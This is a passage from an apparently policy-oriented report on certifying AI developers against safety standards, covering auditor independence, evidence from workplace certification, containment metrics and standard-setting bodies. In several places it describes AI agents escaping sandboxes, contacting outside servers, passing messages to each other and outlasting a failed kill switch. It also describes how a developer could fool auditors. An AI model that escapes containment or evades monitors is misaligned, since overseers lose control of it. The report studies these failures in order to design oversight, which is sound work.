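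The objection is convincing, but it applies to any assessment that a developer writes about itself, including the risk assessments in ISO/IEC 42001. A safety case at least states its claims openly enough for others to challenge them. A standard could require a second team to write the case against continuing the run. That team would need the same access to the model, its own computing budget, and bonuses that do not depend on the release. Before the run continued, the developer would have to answer each of the team's objections in writing and name the person who overruled any that remained.

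Certification auditors could check that the second case exists, that its authors were independent and that the answers came before the decision, but they could not always tell whether the answers were right. If the argument depended on whether a model recognises when it is being tested, the auditors would need a specialist who could rerun the measurement, and the standard should give that specialist access to the model.

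## Do certified management systems make organisations safer?

Most of the evidence on whether certification prevents harm comes from workplace injuries, because they are common enough to count and employers have to record them. The main standards are OHSAS 18001, which covers health and safety management systems, and ISO 45001, which replaced it in 2018. In most studies, certified workplaces do better than uncertified ones, but researchers disagree about whether certification is the reason.

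### Safer firms seek certificates

Suppose 100 warehouses average eight injuries a year each when they obtain a certificate, while 100 similar warehouses without one average ten. Five years later the averages are six and nine. The certified group's average fell by two and the other group's by one, so comparing the changes, which economists call difference-in-differences, gives an estimate that certification prevents one injury per warehouse a year. Comparing only the later averages would give an estimate of three, because it would include the gap of two that existed at the start.

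In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched certified workplaces in the United States to uncertified ones that looked about equally likely to seek certification. They combined government injury data with 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced total injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by an estimated 24%.

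A Danish study found that certified workplaces were already safer before certification, and it found no further improvement afterwards. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was 14% lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification and 15% lower three years after it. Either safer workplaces choose certification, or workplaces improve while they prepare for the first audit. In the second case, certification did some good, but too early for the study to detect.

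The Danish study would probably have detected a benefit as large as the American one. A further 20% cut would have left the certified workplaces with a risk about 31% below the comparison group's, which is outside the study's margin of error for the final figure (3% to 25% below). The starting figure is also uncertain, so the study could have missed a smaller benefit.

Denmark and the United States also treated certified employers differently. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Denmark exempted certified workplaces from visits by the labour inspectorate. American employers got no such exemption. The American injury figures also come from logs that employers keep themselves, and an employer that wants to look safe can leave out minor injuries.

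Other studies have had mixed results. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) found that 211 certified manufacturers listed in the United States improved on safety. The gain was larger where operations were more complex or more tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one step quickly reaches the next. However, the study measured safety violations, which can fall without injuries falling. Madsen and colleagues also mention a large Spanish study in which certified organisations had no better accident rates than others. They cite a 2007 systematic review that found 13 original studies, rated only one as high quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against such systems.

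*Enhancing OSH Performance* reports lower injury rates and fewer deaths among organisations certified to ISO 45001, using data on 100 organisations and a survey of 151 people. A difference between certified and uncertified organisations alone does not show whether the certified ones became safer before or after certification. Italy's accreditation body, Accredia (2024), reports that accidents became less frequent at certified companies, based on a study of about 26,000 of them and a corresponding set without certificates, but Accredia has an interest in the result. The analysis also removed outliers from the accident data, which gives steadier averages but could discard the observations most relevant to catastrophic risk.

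Even a standard that isn't about safety might prevent accidents by making work more orderly. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that adopters of ISO 9001, the quality standard, were far less likely to go out of business. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. They may have had fewer minor accidents but as many expensive ones.

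In these studies, the evidence that certified workplaces are safer is stronger than the evidence that certification makes them safer. That is enough for a customer who only wants to choose a safer supplier. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification itself reduces injuries, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer distinguishes the careful ones. That reduction seems to be somewhere between zero and a fifth.

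The changes a firm makes probably matter more than whether it is certified. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, particularly when nobody at the workplace has to decide to use them. For example, a guard that stops a saw when a hand comes near still works when staff are busy. In the review, efforts to improve the safety climate had more modest effects over short follow-up periods. For AI, this supports requiring design changes and built-in isolation first, and not expecting too much from culture programmes alone.

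### Certified on paper

A firm can pass its audit and then ignore its own procedures for the rest of the year. Researchers call this symbolic adoption, or window dressing. An AI developer doing this would have a detailed procedure for isolating its tests and a signed record for every run, but nobody would have checked that the network was actually isolated.

Madsen and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. In 2017 and 2018 they surveyed 630 certified and 1,917 uncertified Danish workplaces, all of which had a safety committee. One set of questions covered process, such as risk assessments and how far safety formed part of ordinary management, and the other covered practical prevention, such as safety instructions and measures against physical hazards. A workplace counted as weak on either set if its score fell within the range of the bottom 40% of uncertified workplaces.

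| Result | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on process and prevention | 69.2% | 44.8% |
| Strong on process, weak on prevention | 14.8% | 15.3% |
| Weak on process, strong on prevention | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Weak on both | 6.5% | 24.7% |

Most certified workplaces clearly do more than complete paperwork. Workplaces with strong processes but weak prevention come closest to symbolic adoption, and they are about as common among certified workplaces as among uncertified ones. But among workplaces with strong processes, 18% of the certified ones had weak prevention, compared with 25% of the uncertified ones. The 6.5% of certified workplaces that were weak on both are more worrying for auditors, because they had all passed an audit.

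The true share of symbolic adopters may be higher. A manager and an employee representative at each workplace answered the questions, and a "yes" from either one was enough on yes-or-no questions. A firm that makes its practices look better than they are to auditors could do the same with researchers. But a workplace with a low score didn't necessarily break its own rules, since those rules may have been modest.

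Certification made no visible difference to whether workplaces carried out the risk assessments that Danish law requires of everyone. An AI standard would likewise add least where a law already requires the same assessment. The largest difference was in making safety part of ordinary management, where certified workplaces scored 87 out of 100 and the others 60. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, concludes that whether such a system works depends on particular combinations of circumstances inside the firm. An AI management system may therefore do little for a developer whose managers don't already listen to bad news, even if it helps other developers.

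### Who hires the auditor

When a firm chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to overlook symbolic adoption. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested the effect of changing this arrangement, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, in which a private auditor visited three times to measure emissions. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new approval every two years, no audit firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000,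 so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. Half of the plants, chosen at random, had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid that auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by repeating them on unannounced visits. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose figures came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

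Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

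Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because only the worst polluters had much to fear from the regulator if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

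Every plant in the new system received all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently faced a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they now expected checks there too. Higher fees alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could have kept the money without reporting more accurately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. For example, if plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

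AI certification resembles the old Gujarat system. The developer chooses the certification body, pays it, and agrees the audit dates in advance. The main safeguards are the auditors' qualifications and the threat that the certification body will lose its accreditation. A standard could instead require developers to pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would assign and pay auditors. A second team would make unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the checks, such as trying to open an outside web page from a test machine. If an auditor invented ten results, there would be an 89% chance that the second team repeated at least one of those checks.

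Assigning auditors at random would be harder with AI because few firms know enough to audit a frontier developer, and each would need time to learn its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in such cases. Auditors in small markets may also be more protective of their reputations, but the researchers point out that concern for reputation has not kept reports reliable in the United States without regulatory oversight. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant. If nobody could penalise an AI developer for a bad result, more truthful audits would give it less reason to change.

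### The implants that passed every audit

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certified quality system while it filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. A British expert review found that they ruptured two to six times as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

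TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited PIP under the EU's rules for medical devices. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. A court later convicted Mas of fraud.

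The rules required the auditor, TÜV Rheinland, to assess PIP's quality system, examine the design file for the implants, and inspect the company periodically to check that it applied the system. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such an auditor had no general duty to visit unannounced, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that the implants might not meet the requirements. French courts still had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been careless in the work it did, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent.

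Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. That is plausible, because such records would show that a company had bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold, even if its warehouse looked normal. The EU's current medical-device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples where appropriate.

PIP committed fraud by ignoring a sound specification, whereas the manufacturer in the old joke about concrete life jackets faithfully follows a terrible one. At Boeing, many employees could not follow procedures because they did not understand them.

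An AI developer could deceive an auditor as PIP did. It could supply a model with stronger refusals than the one its customers use, or switch on its monitoring only for the week of the audit. To guard against this, an auditor could buy access as an ordinary customer and compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the deployed ones. Computing bills could serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices. If a developer paid for twice as much computing as its declared training runs and services would need, the auditor should ask what the rest was for. A standard should require these checks from the first audit, because an auditor who waits for evidence of fraud before making them may never see any.

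### Measuring what comes before a catastrophe

The evidence from factories and warehouses concerns harms that happen many times a year. A standard for general-purpose AI would aim mainly to prevent disasters that may never have happened before, and measuring its effect by counting them would take far too long. Suppose an uncertified developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and certification halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, researchers would need about 4,700 developer-years of observation in each group, which would take 470 years with ten certified developers and ten uncertified ones.

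Rates of common injuries can also be a poor guide to the risk of disasters. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. A panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was managing the risk of explosions and leaks at its refineries. Handrails and gloves reduce injuries, but they don't prevent workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid. Similarly, a developer could train its bug-fixing agent to delete the wrong files less often without making it less useful to someone attacking a hospital. Lo and colleagues' finding that certification helps more in complex, tightly coupled operations is mildly encouraging for AI, but it is based on violations at manufacturers.

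Nuclear accidents are rare, so regulators study events that could have led to one. When equipment fails at an American reactor, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may estimate how likely the failure was to end in core damage, given the safety systems that still worked. AI developers lack the data for such estimates, but they could grade a near miss by the number of barriers left. If an agent tries to reach an outside server and the network blocks it while a monitor and an engineer are watching, the event is minor. It is more serious if the agent gets through unnoticed and stops only because its task has ended, since no barrier was left.

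| Measure | How outsiders could check it | How a developer could improve the figure without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, graded by barriers left | plant harmless hazards and see how many staff report | classify serious events as minor ones |
| Share of drills in which staff stop the system in time | choose the hour and the engineer without warning | hold drills only when the best team is on duty |
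| Time from the start of an incident to its detection | start simulated escapes at times known only to them | leave out incidents that nobody detected |
| Agreement between audits and back-checks | repeat a random fifth of the auditor's checks | pick an auditor who checks only easy things |

Planting hazards would help show whether reports rose because there was more danger or because staff reported more honestly. Suppose outsiders plant 50 hazards each year. In the first year, staff report 5 of these and 10 real hazards. In the second, they report 20 of the planted hazards and 20 real ones. The reporting rate has risen from 10% to 40%, which implies that the number of real hazards has fallen from about 100 to about 50. This estimate works only if the planted hazards are about as easy to notice as the real ones, so the people who plant them need to know the developer's systems well.

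Detection times need similar care because the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The earliest of Anthropic's known break-ins would have been missing from the average for about seven months. Simulated escapes avoid this problem because outsiders know when each one began. The standard could count a simulated escape as a failure if staff miss it for 24 hours, and report the share of failures alongside the median detection time.

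Drills give clear results, but few of them. If engineers stop the agent in time in all 20 drills in a year, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. If ten developers ran identical drills and shared their results, they would have 200 trials, enough for a useful estimate of the industry's failure rate but still little evidence about any one company.

Measures that produce hundreds of results would allow randomised trials of individual requirements. Suppose a developer has 40 test environments and plans to introduce live monitoring in all of them over a year. It draws lots for the order, and halfway through the year an outside team stages ten simulated escapes in each environment. If staff catch 160 of 200 where monitoring is in place and 120 of 200 where it isn't, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance unless the environments differ a great deal. The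 trial would not require any environment to go without monitoring beyond the year already planned for the rollout.

A trial of certification itself would be harder, because there are at most a few dozen developers. But each year a regulator could randomly choose which developers get an unannounced audit first. Before auditing the rest, it could compare how quickly the two groups detect the same simulated escapes.

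## Who could write the standard, and how fast?

Someone has to write the standard before anyone can test whether certification makes AI developers safer. Formal bodies such as ISO have long experience and a good reputation, but they usually take years to publish a standard. Government institutes and groups of companies can publish guidance within months, though they don't have to win over the people who disagree with them.

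### From proposal to publication

If Canada's standards body wanted an international standard requiring developers to isolate their models during dangerous tests, it would send a proposal to SC 42, the AI committee that ISO shares with the IEC. The committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* Each country's national standards body casts one vote.

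The participating countries normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. It passes if two-thirds of those voting support it and at least five countries promise to send experts. A new management-system standard also needs a study that justifies it. The experts then form a working group and write a draft, which can take a year or more. The committee comments on the draft for about eight weeks, and the experts revise it. National bodies, including those outside the committee, then have 12 weeks to vote and comment in the enquiry stage. If the experts make technical changes after that, a final vote takes another eight weeks before ISO can publish.

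At both the enquiry and the final vote, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If all 45 participating countries vote and no other country does, 12 votes against will block the draft, but if 15 of the 45 abstain, eight are enough. Roberts and Ziosi heard in interviews that countries in the Global South often abstain because they take less part in the work, so a few active countries can have more influence than "one country, one vote" suggests.

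ISO plans its projects to last 18, 24 or 36 months. Faster drafting would shorten a project, but the committee's comment period, the enquiry and the final vote would still take 28 weeks in total.

Models change a lot in that time. In December 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. If ISO had started a two-year project that month, the standard would have been due in December 2026, more than two months after AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI also finds that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If "a few" means four, the tasks become 64 times as long during a two-year project and 512 times as long during a three-year one. A list of hacking tasks that a model must not be able to complete would be obsolete before the final vote, but a rule that someone must check the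 network before a hacking test would stay useful for much longer.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases, but ISO could keep up only if releases were delayed by years.

### The projects under way

Several formal projects overlap with a safety standard for general-purpose AI, but none clearly covers all four pillars.

| Project | Scope | Pillars | Who takes part | Status |
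|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 59420 (United States) | risks unique to frontier AI, such as new cyber or biological threats | mainly the common core | open to industry, government, academia and civil society | seeking contributors in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (international) | testing generative AI | the testing part of the core | experts from SC 42's member countries | in development |
| EN 18286 and related standards (EU) | high-risk uses of AI | mainly the common core | experts from European national bodies, with some outside observers | first standard in effect since October 2026 |
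| GB/T 45654 (China) | generative AI services for the public | safety by design, through rules on training data | companies and research institutes | in effect since November 2025 |

INCITS 59420, a project of the American committee for information technology standards, is the closest match in scope. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people to join it. The committee plans a framework covering all of risk management for the most advanced general-purpose systems. If the work takes as long as an ISO project, it will be ready between December 2027 and June 2029. The announcement doesn't mention preventing weight theft or isolating models, so the committee may leave much of both to others. The "framework" could also turn out to be advice, in which case nobody could be certified for following it.

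The Frontier Model Forum backs the project, and its director told ANSI that the project would keep risk management in step with the technology. The Forum describes itself in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) as an industry-supported non-profit that draws on the expertise of its member firms. It argued for treating frontier AI separately in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to NIST's plan for a standard on testing. Its argument was that frontier safety frameworks often involve far more sophisticated threat modelling (working out who could cause harm, and how) than risk management for other AI does. That is a fair reason to write a separate standard, but it doesn't justify copying the frameworks, to which SaferAI gave a median score of 18%.

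The ISO/IEC project on generative AI concerns test methods, so it may not specify what result is good enough. SC 42 is also working on the safety of AI models, and that work is presumably more relevant to safety by design.

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes six steps in the European process. The European Commission requests a standard, experts draft it, national bodies comment and later vote on it, the European standards bodies publish it, and the Commission checks it against the law before giving it legal effect. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. The first one, EN 18286, took effect almost a year and a half after that deadline.

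The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems. General-purpose models have the Code of Practice instead, which experts drafted in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. The Commission could still request standards for general-purpose models, but a committee would probably struggle to agree on limits, such as how many of 20 beginners a model may help to plan a biological attack. Pouget and colleagues note that a working group may settle a dispute by dropping the disputed material.

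China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has been more willing to set numerical thresholds. Under the technical document it published in 2024, a company draws at least 1,000 test questions at random, and at least 90% of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. GB/T 45654, a national standard, builds on this document. Most of the 31 risks listed in the 2024 document concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass and still break out of its sandbox. But the Chinese figures are a working example of the performance thresholds that ISO's rules keep out of a management-system standard.

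### Faster routes

The US government's standards centre, part of NIST, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. By 16 October, the centre and two security agencies had published ten voluntary practices for accidents during training and testing, after members of a NIST consortium commented on them. The roughly five months from workshop to publication is about a third of the time ISO allows for its quickest projects.

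The practices cover much of the containment pillar. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists giving agents only the access they need, using machines once and then discarding them, allowing connections only to approved addresses, and having ways to stop an agent quickly. The practices also include assuming that agents will find and exploit any misconfiguration, holding drills, using outside auditors, and beginning a training run only when the developer's leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. A few relate to other pillars, such as channels for reporting problems and measures to stop an agent from copying its own weights.

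The agencies also define a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards, and a near miss, which presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the bug-fixing agent opens a connection to an outside server on its own initiative, that is a control incident. It isn't one if the agent was following instructions that a hacker hid in the code it was repairing. The distinction is useful to an investigator, but an engineer who has just seen the connection can't tell which case it is, so a standard should require her to report it in either case.

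Britain's AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The document sets out the technical practices that AISI thinks developers need most urgently and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. AISI can also test practices before recommending them, which would help anyone writing a standard. It has built a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and it has attacked AI companies' internal monitors to find their weaknesses. In a study of protein models, it found that filtering the training data was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training. Britain also agreed with Canada in October to work on AI security standards that are compatible across borders, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

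But AISI depends on others for access to the models. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* states that this access comes through voluntary agreements, and cites September reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Testing of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had resumed by 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A developer or foreign government could therefore make it harder for AISI to finish the research behind a draft standard it disliked.

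Developers can move even faster. On 29 September, OpenAI published draft practices for training, about ten weeks after tracing the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The Indian Express reports that, besides the measures on monitoring and safety cases, the draft includes write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that nobody can alter them before an investigation, and alerts that automatically pause a run. OpenAI expects to revise these practices as it learns more, which would be awkward for a text that needed 28 weeks of comments and votes.

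A week earlier, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had proposed common measurements, rules for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to connect national and international standards. AI safety institutes around the world would help set the standards through the American centre, according to Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*. The standards could also cover human oversight of automated AI research and common severity levels for incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Common levels would be valuable because two developers can grade the same escape differently. Most of the proposals would add to the common core but do little for safety culture or protecting weights.

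OpenAI added that its standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release. It wants binding rules to come from national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs called for mandatory American safety requirements based on capability. These would include independent assessment and evaluations that a model must undergo before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

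The Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026, plans to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says this should produce evidence that several organisations can reuse. A hotel that buys a chatbot, for example, could rely on an assessment of the underlying model and check only its own booking system. The Linux Foundation, which hosts Appia, names 13 initial members, all of them companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Siemens.

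*Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* describes the Linux Foundation as a neutral venue where rivals can work together without one company controlling the outcome. Companies such as Google and Microsoft could still agree on something that suits them both at the public's expense. Appia's specifications could also become international standards fairly quickly, because Appia operates under the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation subsidiary that can submit finished specifications to ISO and the IEC for a vote. A Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a program became an ISO/IEC standard this way in 2021. Roberts and Ziosi warn that such shortcuts involve less rigorous scrutiny and a risk of corporate capture.

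### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards and concluded that formal bodies should not try to standardise the frontier of AI. They propose that ISO write general rules for well-understood problems, especially management standards that support certification, while safety institutes and industry groups write the detailed specifications and revise them often. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, and AISI might specify how to run the tests.

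Roberts and Ziosi considered replacing the formal standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's standards lost out to those of a newer group of engineers. But internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect. An AI developer's product works just as well if a competitor isolates its tests differently, so developers have less reason to agree on strict rules unless someone pushes them. Governments already rely on ISO's standards, and certification bodies audit against them. They also considered speeding ISO up, but thought this would weaken the consensus that makes its standards worth having and still leave it slower than the newer bodies.

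Their evidence comes from a case study of fairness in language models, which they don't claim is representative. It probably makes formal bodies look less suited to safety than they are, because countries disagree more about fairness. One interviewee pointed out that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for spotting discrimination would be illegal to use in Britain. By contrast, countries seem unlikely to disagree about whether a model in a hacking test should be able to reach a real hospital.

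The proposed division works well for safety culture. Aviation and nuclear power have used protected reporting, authority to stop work and independent audits for decades, so ISO could write those requirements now. Only the list of near misses would need frequent revision, and the American definitions are a starting point for it. The division also works well for information security. The formal standard would contain the duty to meet a security level, and a specification would set out the measures for each level. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have already written much of that specification.

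Containment is harder to assign because the hazard is new but several of the remedies are old. The break-ins by agents under test date from 2026, yet biology laboratories have long had to verify their containment before starting work. If ISO left the whole subject to newer bodies because it seemed too new, it would delay a rule it could draft quickly. The committee should therefore decide requirement by requirement. The formal standard should require verification of isolation without specifying the sandbox software.

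The division works least well for safety by design. ISO could require a developer to record which design options it considered and why it rejected them. But the more important questions, such as which subjects to filter out of the training data and how much hostile fine-tuning the model must withstand, depend on research that changes every few months, so the specification would have to settle them. It would then contain nearly everything that matters, and its writers would in effect write the standard.

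If the formal standard cites a particular edition of the specification, it goes out of date, but if it cites the latest edition, a small technical body can change the requirements without another vote. One compromise would let that body tighten the requirements on its own but require the formal committee's consent to loosen them.

Neither standards bodies nor developer consortia are well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that standards bodies are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds and have little tradition of handling questions of value. A consortium of developers would be setting limits on its own members. Decisions such as how many beginners a model may help are better left to a legislature or a regulator accountable to one.

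### Who gets a say

One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people well to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. Another thought newcomers need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, and some projects take no longer than that. Some companies also place experts in several countries' committees, so one company can influence several votes. If 15 countries abstained, a company would need to sway only eight others to block a draft.

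Leaving the developers out would also be a mistake. Until OpenAI published its account of the July incident, few others knew that agents could get out through a service that supplied them with software, or that they were leaving each other messages. Without that knowledge, a committee might have written rules for the wrong part of the system. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, but the company now says it takes part in SC 42. This should improve the drafts if other members can tell whether an objection is about engineering or cost.

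At present, outsiders can't easily check who shaped a standard. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information about who proposed or drafted particular standards, and Pouget and colleagues report that European experts aren't allowed to reveal the contents of working drafts. A committee could let developers comment on every clause while limiting their share of the drafting group. It could also publish each proposed change with the name of the proposer's employer. If a requirement for outside testing disappeared between two drafts, anyone could then see which employer's staff had proposed removing it.

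Civil-society groups, small firms and participants from poorer countries mostly lack the time and money to take part. Standards bodies don't pay their experts, and public funds cover only some of the costs. Inviting more people to occasional meetings can backfire. Interviewees complained that newcomers who couldn't attend regularly would reopen questions the group had nearly settled. Paying a few people to stay for the whole project would be better. Ten full-time experts at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, less than half the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July incident.

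Readers usually have to buy formal standards, and the standards bodies depend on the income. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see four European standards, three of them on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. Pouget and colleagues were unsure how the litigation would affect the bodies' funding. A safety standard for AI should be free to read, so that an engineer who suspects her manager has broken it doesn't have to buy a copy to check. A small levy on certified developers could replace the lost income.

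### Whether to start now

In 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung argued for investing early in safety standards for advanced AI. The EU's experience since then supports them on timing. It wrote a law that relied on standards nobody had yet drafted, missed its own deadline for them, and has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later. A government that decided after a serious accident to make a general-purpose AI standard compulsory would also find none ready, and would probably adopt whatever text was closest to finished.

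Sceptics can reply that a standard written early may be the wrong one. Roberts and Ziosi note that many existing AI standards assume systems that sort things, such as job applications, into categories, and are hard to apply to language models. Containment rules written in 2022 might have assumed a chatbot that could not take actions. A weak standard can also do harm if it lets a government treat the matter as settled.

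The objection applies more to technical details than to people and procedures. Someone who started learning the committee process in June 2026, when INCITS asked for contributors, would be comfortable with it by the end of 2027, when the group might be voting on a draft. A committee could also start with requirements that other industries have already tried, such as protected reporting and an isolation check before each dangerous test, and add the less settled ones at the first revision.

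## How could compliance be enforced?

Someone has to give developers a reason to follow a standard. The reason can be as weak as the embarrassment of breaking a public promise or as strong as a law against releasing a model without a licence. Customers, insurers, courts, industry bodies and compulsory auditors can also apply pressure.

### Promises

When a developer publicly promises to follow a standard, journalists, customers and its own staff can compare its conduct with the promise. If the developer breaks the promise, it loses some of their trust, but it can usually avoid even that loss by changing the promise first.

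A new Anthropic policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause when safeguards fall short. Nobody outside the company could penalise it for the change. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would hurt it most. It now publishes risk reports and a safety roadmap, so outsiders get more information but a weaker commitment. Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them is reasonable, but it is also a good reason not to rely on promises.

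A law can make it harder for developers to break their safety commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore penalize a developer for breaking a commitment in its framework, but probably not if the developer withdrew that commitment first, even a day earlier.

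President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent board members read the results. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the one-page text goes no further on legislation than suggesting it may make sense "over time".

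An outside auditor could test whether a company's controls work. On 20 September, for example, an automated kill switch failed and the model it should have stopped ran for over two hours, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start a month before those standards are in place. Because the deadlines are public, a reporter can at least ask each company on 1 January which auditor it has hired.

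### Customers and insurers

A buyer can make certification a condition of the contract. A hospital group that wants the bug-fixing agent could demand a certificate whose scope includes training and testing, and the right to end the contract if the developer loses it. A developer without the certificate would lose the business. Large buyers can change an industry this way, as the Pentagon is trying to do by requiring suppliers to meet set cybersecurity levels. A company that lies to win federal work can also owe three times the government's losses under the US False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the lie can receive a share of the money recovered.

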